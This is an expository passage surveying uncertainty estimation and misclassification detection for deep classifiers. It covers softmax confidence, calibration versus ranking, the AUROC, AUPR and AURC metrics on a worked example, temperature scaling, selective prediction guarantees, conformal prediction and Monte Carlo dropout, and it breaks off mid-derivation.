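# Uncertainty estimation for deep classifiers and how well it detects their errors

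## Classifier uncertainty and how error detectors are scored

A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as labeling a photograph "cat" or "dog". Uncertainty estimation gives each prediction a numerical confidence score, which should be higher when the prediction is right. Misclassification detection, also called failure prediction, is the task of using such a score to separate right predictions from wrong ones without access to the true labels.

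According to *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), deployed vision systems usually accept a prediction automatically when its confidence score is high and abstain when the score is low. They therefore accept any error that has a high score. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) point to medical triage systems that already work this way, with software handling only the cases it classifies with high confidence.

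### From an input to a predicted class

A picture enters the network as an array of pixel values. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before it, and the layer just before the output produces the features, a vector that summarises the picture for the purpose of telling the classes apart. From the features a final layer computes one raw score per class, usually as a weighted sum. These raw scores are the logits. They can be negative and have no fixed scale, so the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, give the softmax output of class j as

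exp(z_j) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)).

The classifier predicts the class with the largest output. That output, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is also the standard confidence score.

This procedure cannot return "none of these" because the outputs sum to one over the listed classes. A network trained on cats and dogs divides all of its probability between cat and dog, whatever the picture shows. Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018) write in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information* that such a network "classifies inside the prescribed label space".

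Gawlikowski and colleagues explain why a classifier trained on cats and dogs will very likely not label a picture of a bird 50 per cent cat and 50 per cent dog. The bird's features fit the cat class badly, but they may fit the dog class even worse, and the probability then goes to cat. In an invented example, a real cat gets logits of 2.0 for cat and 0.5 for dog, which give a softmax output for cat of 0.82. The bird gets −1 for cat and −3 for dog, low values that reflect a poor fit to both, yet its output for cat is 0.88, higher than the real cat's. This happens because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, not on whether both are low.

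The MSP also reduces all of a model's features to a single number. ViT-B/16, a common image model, has 768 of them. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* argues that this reduction creates a structural blind spot, because small changes to the features in 767 of the 768 independent directions leave the score unchanged to a first approximation. The same would be true of any single smooth score computed from 768 numbers, so the count is not specific to the MSP. The MSP does discard information in the features, but only experiments can show whether that information helps to find errors.

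### Data uncertainty, model uncertainty and the kinds of input

Data uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data of the same sort would not remove it. Gawlikowski and colleagues trace it to information lost when the real world is represented as a data sample. An image may have too few pixels to show the relevant detail, or an annotator may have mislabeled it. In one of their examples, a city and a forest produce nearly the same temperature reading, so no classifier can tell them apart from temperature alone.

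Model uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. The architecture may be a poor fit for the problem, training may have ended at a poor solution, or the training set may have held few examples like the current input. More data or a better model could reduce this uncertainty. Much of the literature calls data uncertainty aleatoric and model uncertainty epistemic. Methods that make several predictions per input often split the entropy of the averaged prediction into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part.

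Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention and not a property of the data, because the same variability can count as either depending on the class of model and the features one chooses. In the thermometer example, the confusion of city with forest looked irreducible, but adding a camera removes it.

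An error detector does not need to separate the two, since either can cause a wrong answer. The kind of input matters more when testing a detector, and there are three kinds.

- **Familiar inputs** come from the same source as the training data. The network still gets some of them wrong, because the picture lacks the decisive evidence or because the model fits the data poorly.
- **Shifted inputs** look different from the training data but still belong to one of the known classes. A blurred photograph of a dog is one, and so is a scan from another hospital's machine. The name for the change itself is distribution shift.
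- **Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs** belong, in the strict sense of the term, to none of the known classes. The bird shown to the cat-and-dog network is the standard case.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses a hypothetical classifier for apes and bears to illustrate how inputs can differ from the training data. An ape of a breed missing from the training set is a shifted input. A meerkat is out-of-distribution (OOD) but close to the task, and a photograph of a house number is OOD and far from it.

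A classifier's answer to an OOD input is always wrong, but its answer to a shifted input may well be right. A detector scored only on spotting unusual inputs is rewarded for flagging a blurred dog that the network classified correctly, and for letting through an ordinary dog that the network mistook for a cat. Neither helps to catch errors. Jaeger and colleagues add that the label "unusual" is subjective for shifted inputs, since someone must decide how much blur is enough, while whether the prediction was right has a definite answer. They conclude that where a classifier exists and its errors are the concern, detectors should be scored on how well they find those errors.

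### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. Detecting errors instead requires wrong predictions to receive lower scores than right ones, so only the order of the scores matters.

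A classifier that is right on 80 per cent of its inputs and assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every prediction has zero calibration error, because its confidence equals its accuracy. But the score is useless for detecting errors, because it gives no reason to check one prediction before another. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives a simpler example, a model for four equally common classes that outputs 0.25 for each class on every input. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its output gives no basis for choosing a class. Gillis and Trappenberg call such methods "well calibrated yet uninformative".

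Conversely, an overconfident model can still detect its errors well, as Bernhardt and colleagues showed in a small simulation. They drew 10,000 cases, each with its own probability of being classified correctly, anywhere between 0 and 1. One model used that probability as its confidence. Another made the same predictions but set its confidence to 0.9 plus a tenth of that probability, so it always fell between 0.9 and 1. The calibration errors were 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second. Both separated right from wrong predictions equally well, because the rescaling kept the cases in the same order.

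Sources differ on how these two properties are related. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), another textbook, presents ranking as the weaker requirement, because correctly ordered scores can be mapped to calibrated values by some function that preserves their order. Jaeger and colleagues treat calibration and ranking as independent, so that a score can have either without the other. They differ mostly because they use the word calibration differently. In the textbook's sense, a calibrated score equals the true chance of being right for each input, so it also ranks the inputs correctly. Calibration as people measure it only requires scores to be right on average over all inputs that share a score, so the constant score 0.8 can meet it without ranking the inputs at all.

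Researchers began treating ranking as a separate problem fairly early. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) proposed ranking predictions first and calibrating afterwards, arguing that effective methods for calibrating a finished ranking already existed.

### Scoring a detector on ten predictions

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, eight right and two wrong. The table lists them from highest to lowest confidence. Coverage is the share of predictions the system accepts if it stops at a given row, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted.

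| Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 |
| 0.98 | right | 20% | 0 |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0 |
| 0.93 | right | 40% | 0 |
| 0.90 | right | 50% | 0 |
| 0.88 | **wrong** | 60% | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| 0.85 | right | 70% | 1/7 = 0.143 |
| 0.70 | right | 80% | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 0.60 | right | 90% | 1/9 = 0.111 |
| 0.55 | **wrong** | 100% | 2/10 = 0.200 |

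**AUROC.** The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of right predictions that score above a threshold against the share of wrong predictions that do, for every possible threshold. AUROC is the area under that curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, interpret it as the chance that a randomly drawn right prediction scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, which makes it easy to compute by hand. Eight right and two wrong predictions form 16 pairs. The error at 0.55 scores below all eight right predictions and the error at 0.88 scores below five, so 13 pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.8125. A random score would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect one would get 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, on which 0.8 to 0.9 is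 "good". For OOD detection the calculation is the same, with known and unknown inputs in place of right and wrong predictions.

**AUPR** is the area under the precision-recall curve. With errors as the positive class, precision is the share of flagged predictions that are errors, and recall is the share of all errors that are flagged. The detector flags predictions in order of confidence, starting with the lowest. The first, at 0.55, is an error, so precision is 1 and recall is 1/2. To reach the error at 0.88, the detector must also flag three correct predictions, so precision falls to 2/5 as recall reaches 1. The usual approximation of the area weights each precision by the gain in recall at that step, which gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. A random score would give about 0.2, the share of errors in the set.

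If correct predictions are the positive class instead, the same scores on the same ten predictions give an AUPR of 0.95, and the random level rises to 0.8. The gap can be far wider on real data. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a classifier of handwritten digits that made errors on 1.69 per cent of its test images. Its AUPR was 100 per cent with correct predictions as positives and 48 per cent with errors as positives, against random levels of 98 and 1.7 per cent. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which class was positive and how common it was. AUROC does not depend on which class is positive, because it stays the same when the labels are swapped and the order of the scores is reversed.

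**Selective risk and AURC.** In the table, selective risk is 0 up to 50 per cent coverage and reaches 0.2, the ordinary error rate, when the system accepts every prediction, but it does not rise steadily in between. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that rejecting more predictions usually lowers the risk, but not always. Here, cutting coverage from 90 to 60 per cent raises the risk from 0.111 to 0.167, because the cut removes three correct predictions and keeps the confident error. With thousands of predictions, the curve is normally much smoother. Geifman and colleagues plotted one for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with the MSP as the score. The risk was about 0.29 at full coverage and about 0.06 when the system rejected the less confident half.

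AURC, the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. For the ten predictions, it is the mean of the last column, 0.746/10, or about 0.075. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as an estimate of how well the system will do if somebody picks the target coverage at random. This makes it useful when nobody knows yet how the system will be run, but less useful when a hospital has already decided that it can review one case in ten.

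The AURC of 0.075 lies between the best achievable value and the average for a random order. Placing both errors at the bottom of the list would give the best value, 0.031, which is above zero because full coverage includes the errors however good the order is. A random order averages 0.2. Geifman and colleagues subtract the best achievable value from the measured one and call the difference excess AURC, which here is 0.0746 − 0.0311, or about 0.043.

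Papers also differ in how they compute AURC. Jaeger and colleagues join the points of the curve with straight lines and extend it to zero coverage, which gives about 0.065 for the same ten predictions. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) also uses straight lines but divides the area by the coverage range between the first and last points, which gives about 0.072. The differences shrink as the test set grows, but on a small test set they can be as large as the gap between two competing methods, so AURC values are comparable only when they are computed the same way.

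AUROC can improve when the classifier itself gets worse. Suppose a change in training turns the right prediction at 0.60 into a wrong one and changes nothing else. The classifier now makes three errors in ten, but the new error is easy to spot near the bottom of the list, so AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.90. AURC also rises, from 0.075 to 0.096, but a higher AURC is worse. Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC for this reason. Bernhardt and colleagues prefer AUROC, because a more accurate classifier can have a lower risk-coverage curve even if its confidence score is no better at finding errors. AUROC is therefore suited to comparing scores on one fixed classifier, while AURC is suited to comparing whole systems. Newer measures try to fix the weaknesses of both.

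### From a score to a referral

To use the score, someone must choose a threshold. The system returns the predicted class when the score reaches the threshold and otherwise refers the case to a reviewer. With a threshold of 0.90, the system in the example accepts five predictions, all correct, and refers five. The reviewer corrects two errors and also spends time checking three correct predictions. With a threshold of 0.60, the reviewer sees one case and corrects it, but the system accepts the error at 0.88. Any threshold high enough to catch that error also refers the correct predictions at 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60. The better setting depends on how much harm an undetected error does and how valuable the reviewer's time is, and the score measures neither.

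For each level of coverage, the 2026 study of Pap smears, the cell samples used in cervical screening, keeps the predictions with the highest calibrated class probability and defers the rest. Deferring a case does not guarantee a right answer, though. Bernhardt and colleagues cite evidence that a model's wrong prediction can mislead even expert readers.

In practice the operator fixes the threshold beforehand on validation data, which are labelled cases not used in training. Jaeger and colleagues give two typical rules: refer only 20 per cent of cases, or refer enough that at most 5 per cent errors remain. Both rules need a good ranking but not calibrated scores.

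Guarantees on risk require future data to resemble the validation data. Jaeger and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with ConfidNet, a small network trained to supply the confidence score, and an algorithm that looks for the highest coverage that keeps risk within a guaranteed limit, which they set at 0.15. On new images of the same kind, the risk stayed within the limit. As they corrupted the images more strongly, the risk among accepted predictions began to exceed it.

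OOD inputs can make a threshold fail more abruptly. Suppose an eleventh input is a bird, which the network labels "cat" with confidence 0.97. At the threshold of 0.90, which had let no errors through, the system now accepts six predictions, one of them wrong, and selective risk rises from 0 to 0.167. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, also count every accepted OOD input as an error. They propose using two scores, each with its own threshold, to check first whether the input belongs to the known classes and then whether to trust the label.

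## Softmax confidence, the baseline set in 2016

Researchers were rejecting predictions with a low maximum softmax probability (MSP) long before 2016. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes the practice as neural-network folklore and cites papers from 1995 and 2000 that describe it. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the MSP on images, text and speech, and asked later authors to use it as a baseline for any new detector. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

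### What the 2016 tests found

To test error detection, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained an ordinary classifier on each task, ran it on the test set and measured how well the MSP separated correct predictions from incorrect ones.

| Task | Test error | AUROC | Mean MSP of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs in 10 classes | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
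| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.3% | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Parts of speech, newspaper text | 3.7% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Parts of speech, tweets | 12.6% | 0.89 | 0.69 |

Every AUROC is far above 0.5, the value for a random score. The last column shows that the MSP should not be read as the probability of being right, because the digit classifier's mistakes had an average confidence of 86 per cent. They were still detectable because its correct answers usually scored even higher. On the three image tasks, the AUROC falls as the test error rises.

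The OOD detection tests mixed the test set with inputs from other sources. The MSP separated CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95, and handwritten digits from printed letters with 0.85. It did worse when the new inputs resembled the training data. A newsgroup classifier trained without five of the twenty subjects gave an AUROC of 0.75 on posts about those five, and a part-of-speech tagger for newspaper text reached only 0.61 on weblogs. Weblog words do have a correct tag from the known list, so under the stricter definition they are shifted inputs. The digit classifier's average confidence on random noise was 91 per cent, even though noise resembles nothing in the training set.

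Hendrycks and Gimpel also showed that the baseline could be beaten. They added a decoder that reconstructs the input from the network's internal activations, and trained a small extra network to tell clean examples from artificially distorted ones. In OOD tests on speech, the average AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.97. The comparison slightly favoured the new method because only the extra network had been trained on distorted speech, although the test used other kinds of distortion. Five years later, the 2021 survey still called the MSP a "general-purpose baseline that is nontrivial to surpass".

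### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared an old five-layer network, LeNet, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was far higher than its accuracy. To put a number on this, they used expected calibration error (ECE). For n predictions in bins B₁ to B_M of equal width, it is

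ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in a bin, acc(Bₘ) their accuracy and conf(Bₘ) their mean confidence.

Sorting the ten predictions from the earlier risk-coverage table into four bins of width 0.25 puts seven in the top bin, with a mean confidence of 0.926 and an accuracy of 6/7, or 0.857, and three in the bin below, with a mean confidence of 0.617 and an accuracy of 0.667. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.069 + 0.3 × 0.050, or about 0.063. With two bins, all ten predictions share a bin and the ECE drops to 0.033, because the overconfidence at the top and the underconfidence below partly cancel. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins and got 4.9 per cent for LeNet and 16.5 per cent for the ResNet.

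Calibration error was higher in deeper and wider networks, in networks with batch normalization (which rescales activations during training), and in networks with little weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Guo and colleagues suggest a mechanism, though they do not claim to have proved causes. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower this loss further only by pushing those probabilities closer to 1. In one CIFAR-100 run, test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the network was overfitting this loss, so its accuracy improved while its probabilities got worse.

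Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one positive number T before the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the outputs and a T below 1 sharpens them. The operator picks the T that gives the lowest loss on validation data. The largest logit stays the largest, so no predicted class changes. Temperature scaling cut the ResNet's calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 5.5 to 1.9 per cent. A more flexible variant, which fits a matrix instead of one number, overfitted the validation set and raised the CIFAR-100 figure to 25.5 per cent. Both methods assume that validation data and later inputs come from the same source.

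Does temperature scaling also help to find errors? With two classes it cannot make any difference, because the MSP then depends only on the gap between the two logits and every T preserves the order of the gaps. With three or more classes, it can put inputs in a different order:

| Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input A: 1, 0, −20 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| Input B: 1.8, 0, 0 | 0.752 | 0.552 |

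The classifier is more confident about B at T = 1 but about A at T = 2. Input A has one rival class close behind the top class and another far behind, while B has two rivals, both further behind than A's close one. At very low temperatures, only the gap between the two largest logits affects the order, and B's gap is wider (1.8 against 1). At very high temperatures, the order depends on how far the largest logit exceeds the mean of all the logits, and A's margin is much larger (7.3 against 1.2). Choosing T for calibration therefore also changes the error detector, and the new order may be better or worse.

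### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that no choice of T fixes the softmax's high confidence on such distant inputs. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat borders. Inside a region, each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

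When an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually stays in one region, because the regions are convex and finite in number. The difference between any two logits then changes linearly with α. One logit's lead over the rest keeps growing, so the MSP approaches 1. This holds for almost every x, provided only that no two classes have identical weights in that region.

Suppose the gap between two logits is 0.5α. The MSP is 0.73 at α = 2 and 0.99995 at α = 20. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, so the MSP reaches 0.99995 at α = 40 instead. Temperature scaling therefore only moves the overconfidence to larger values of α.

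Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to photographs. Hein and colleagues therefore tested networks on images of random noise, which they scaled up until the network was 99.9 per cent confident. This took a median factor of 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They then forced the pixels back into the valid range, and standard networks were still more than 95 per cent confident on at least 98.7 per cent of the images. A camera would not produce such noise. On real photographs of house numbers, the CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.80, against 0.95 on its own test images. The MSP distinguished the two sets with an AUROC of 0.85, which is well short of reliable but much better than the theorem might suggest.

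The theorem depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training points, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. For ReLU networks, they proposed adding noise images to training, searching near each one for a version that the network is confident about, and penalizing that confidence. This raised the AUROC against house numbers from 0.85 to 0.98 with no loss of accuracy. The AUROC against CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10, stayed at about 0.85, so training on noise evidently does not help with unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs.

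### Accepting predictions with a guarantee

Geifman and El-Yaniv asked for something more practical than a good score: a threshold that keeps selective risk below a limit chosen in advance. The user names a target risk, say 2 per cent, and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. The algorithm sorts labelled validation images by confidence, tries a threshold and counts the errors among the images it accepts. From that count it computes an upper bound on the true risk, namely the error rate b at which so few errors would occur with probability δ. For k errors among m accepted images, b solves

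Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of m. If the bound is below the target, the algorithm tries a lower threshold to accept more. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Since it tests several thresholds, it has to divide δ among them.

If there are no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)ᵐ = δ. Guaranteeing a risk below 1 per cent with δ = 0.001 at a single fixed threshold then requires 688 accepted images, all classified correctly. A search on 5,000 validation images tests 13 thresholds, which raises the number to 943. So a clinic with a few hundred labelled cases cannot get a guarantee this strict, however good its score is.

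With the MSP as the score and δ = 0.001, a CIFAR-10 network with a target risk of 1 per cent accepted 79 per cent of new test images and misclassified 0.9 per cent of those. With a target of 2 per cent, a CIFAR-100 network could accept only 21 per cent of its images, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet only 26 per cent. The guarantee holds for any score, but a score that ranks images poorly lowers coverage and can leave the algorithm with a bound far from the target.

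The guarantee assumes that the validation images and all later inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. Jaeger and colleagues broke this assumption when they corrupted the images in their CIFAR-100 experiment, so the risk rose above its limit. The guarantee also covers only the average over accepted predictions, so the error rate for a rare disease could be much higher than the target without violating it.

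Conformal prediction, a statistical method older than deep learning, returns a set of classes for each input and guarantees that the set contains the true class with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. In a simple version, the operator takes 99 labelled cases not used in training and computes a misfit for each, equal to 1 minus the softmax output for its true class. For a 90 per cent guarantee, the cut-off is the 90th smallest misfit. The set for a new input includes every class whose misfit does not exceed the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.7, a class needs a softmax output of at least 0.3 to be included. Outputs of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 then produce a set of one class, and outputs of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 produce a set of two.

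The proof is a counting argument. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its misfit is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among them all, so it falls within the first 90 with at least 90 per cent probability. The cases must be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them was equally likely, but they need not be independent. The guarantee also holds if the softmax outputs are uncalibrated, though a bad classifier gets larger sets.

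This guarantee is limited as a basis for automatic acceptance. The 90 per cent is an average over all inputs, so the true class may be missing much more often from the sets for a difficult group. It also does not limit the error rate among sets with a single class, which a system would want to accept without review. For an OOD input such as the bird, no set can contain the true class.

### When better calibration makes errors harder to find

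The gap between calibration and ranking is easy to construct on paper, and Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found it in practice. They trained networks with several methods known to improve calibration and measured how well the MSP then found errors. Mixup trains on blends of two images with blended labels. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the true class, for example from 1 to 0.91 in a ten-class problem, and gives the rest to the other classes. Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the network already classifies with confidence. These are their results for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs:

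| Training | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 | Errors accepted when 95% of right predictions are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.908 | 9.9 | 45.0% |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 15.1 | 41.2% |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 24.5 | 44.8% |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 10.7 | 45.9% |

Mixup reduced this network's calibration error from 4.1 to 3.0 per cent and focal loss reduced it to 1.6 per cent, but neither improved the AUROC. Label smoothing lowered the AUROC the most. The last column shows that at a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of the right predictions, the smoothed network let through no more errors than the standard one. This suggests that its AUROC fell because some errors ranked among the most confident right answers. Such errors harm a system that accepts only its surest predictions far more than one that refers only a few doubtful cases.

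Zhu and colleagues say the calibration methods cause this effect by lowering the confidence of correct predictions, so that it overlaps more with the confidence of wrong ones. Label smoothing with a target of 0.91, for example, does not reward the model for being more confident on an easy image than on a merely plausible one. However, mixup improved AURC on CIFAR-100 for three of the four architectures they tested. For one of these three, a wide ResNet, AUROC still fell slightly (from 0.878 to 0.875), so AURC presumably improved because the model made fewer errors, not because it ranked its predictions better.

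In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), Zhu and colleagues report that none of the popular calibration and OOD methods they tested consistently beat the MSP baseline at failure prediction. They propose training networks to reach flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes barely affect the loss. Their intuition is that correct predictions keep their confidence under such changes while wrong ones lose some of it, and they treat this stability as a kind of confidence margin. They combined two techniques, one that looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss and another that averages the weights from several points in training. The combination beat the best earlier training method for failure prediction on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. They don't prove that flatness helps confidence rank correct predictions above wrong ones, so the link remains a hypothesis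 with experimental support.

### Five hundred classifiers, and a repair

Most of these results come from small images and a handful of architectures. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared 523 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, using each model's MSP as its confidence score, and found large differences. The best model, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), was 99 per cent accurate on the 47 per cent of images where it was most confident. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, did not reach 95 per cent accuracy at any coverage, because it made too many errors among its most confident predictions. Yet it had better overall accuracy and a better AURC than a small vision transformer trained for flat minima, which stayed above 95 per cent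 at every coverage below one half. Someone who needs to meet a strict accuracy threshold could therefore pick the wrong model by comparing either overall accuracy or AURC.

Among training methods, knowledge distillation helped most. It trains a network to reproduce the outputs of another network, the teacher. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in the training method, and distillation almost always raised the AUROC, even when the teacher itself had a poor AUROC. CLIP, an image-text model that classifies a picture by matching it with written class names, also did well without training on the ImageNet labels. Larger models were not consistently better. In one family of architectures, the AUROC improved with size while calibration worsened, and in another, calibration improved while the AUROC worsened.

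Calibration had also changed since 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) re-examined the claim that modern networks are poorly calibrated, using newer families of models. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary, the most recent non-convolutional networks were well calibrated, which makes architecture a major factor. The overconfidence of the 110-layer ResNet therefore reflects its type and training and does not generalize to all large networks.

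The two large comparisons disagree about temperature scaling. Zhu and colleagues found that a temperature T fitted on validation data made error detection slightly worse, and that even the best T, chosen using the test labels, hardly helped. Galil and colleagues found consistent and large gains in AUROC. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* suggests a possible reason, reporting that the classifiers whose ranking is easiest to repair tend to be underconfident. An underconfident model needs a T below 1, which makes the ranking depend more on the gap between the two largest logits, while an overconfident model needs a T above 1. Zhu and colleagues' baseline networks were trained in the standard way, which tends to produce overconfidence, whereas public collections contain many models trained with label smoothing or mixup. This difference might explain the disagreement, though that is a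 conjecture.

The same study tested more than 20 ways to compute a better score from the logits of 84 ImageNet classifiers, without retraining them. Such a score might divide the largest logit by the overall size of the logit vector, so that this size no longer affects how predictions are ranked. To compare models fairly, the study used a version of AURC adjusted for accuracy. With the best-tuned score for each model, models of similar accuracy performed about equally well at selective classification, including some that had been very poor at it. Much of the spread among the 523 classifiers may therefore come from how the MSP is computed from the logits rather than from missing information. Under distribution shift, performance fell only about as much as the drop in accuracy would predict.

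This weakens the case for choosing a model by its MSP ranking, at least where labelled data are available to tune a replacement. The training method still matters, however. In 2026, Li and colleagues trained two small ResNets on CIFAR-100, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels to match. CutMix made the network slightly more accurate and better at detecting OOD inputs, but it worsened the MSP's AURC on images from known classes, much as label smoothing had on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues still use the MSP to find errors on known classes and pair it with a separate score for OOD inputs.

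## Dropout and other approximate Bayesian methods, from 2016

Every score so far comes from one network with fixed weights. Training could have ended at other weights that fit the same data about as well, and those weights might give a different answer for a new picture. Bayesian methods average the predictions of all possible weight settings, giving more influence to those that the training data support. When the settings disagree about a picture, the averaged confidence drops. This could expose errors that a single network makes with a high MSP.

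### An average over all possible weights

For an input x, training data D and weights θ, the Bayesian prediction is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

The first factor is the softmax output for class y from a network with weights θ. The second is the posterior, the probability of those weights given the training data. Bayes' theorem gives it as

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

The prior p(θ) is how plausible the weights θ are before training, the likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that a network with those weights assigns to the training labels, and the evidence p(D) is the constant that makes the posterior integrate to one.

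Suppose a network has only two possible weight settings, A and B, each with a prior probability of 0.5. The likelihood of the training labels is 0.08 under A and 0.02 under B. The evidence is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.05, so the posterior probability is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. For a new picture, A outputs a cat probability of 0.9 and B outputs 0.1. The Bayesian prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, whereas ordinary training would keep only A and output 0.9.

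A real network has far too many weight settings to sum over. If each weight could take only ten values, 100 weights would already allow 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, and modern networks have millions of weights. The integral has no closed formula either. Comparing two given settings is easy, though. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) points out that the usual training loss, cross-entropy plus weight decay, is the negative logarithm of the posterior up to a constant, with weight decay acting as a Gaussian prior. Approximate methods use this to find a simple distribution, or a limited number of weight settings, to stand in for the whole posterior.

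### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique against overfitting that sets a random selection of activations to zero for each training example. Users normally switch it off after training and rescale the weights to compensate. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, which appeared at a conference in 2016, proposed leaving it on:

1. Train the network with dropout, for example with a probability of 0.5 that each activation before the last layer becomes zero.
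2. For a new input, keep dropout on and draw a fresh random pattern of zeros.
3. Run the input through the network T times, with a new pattern each time.
4. Average the T softmax outputs, predict the class with the largest average, and compute a confidence score from the average or from the spread.

A network that already uses dropout needs no retraining, but each input requires T passes, which can run in parallel. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) used 20 passes and placed its only dropout layer just before the final layer. This placement lets a program compute the features once and repeat only the final layer.

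Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the method on a digit classifier by rotating an image of a 1 in steps and running 100 passes on each of the 12 resulting images. The classifier labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. For the images labelled 5, the outputs varied widely between passes, and they suggest sending such inputs to a human annotator. But one rotated digit is not enough evidence to tell how often the passes disagree on errors in general. Their numerical comparisons covered regression, where dropout had the best predictive likelihood on all ten data sets, and a small game-like task. They did not measure how well the uncertainty scores separate correct from incorrect classifications.

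### Why dropout training counts as Bayesian inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions q(θ). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures closeness. It is the average of log q(θ) − log p(θ) over weights drawn from q, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Nobody can compute the divergence from the posterior directly, because it contains the unknown evidence. Training therefore maximizes the evidence lower bound (ELBO) instead:

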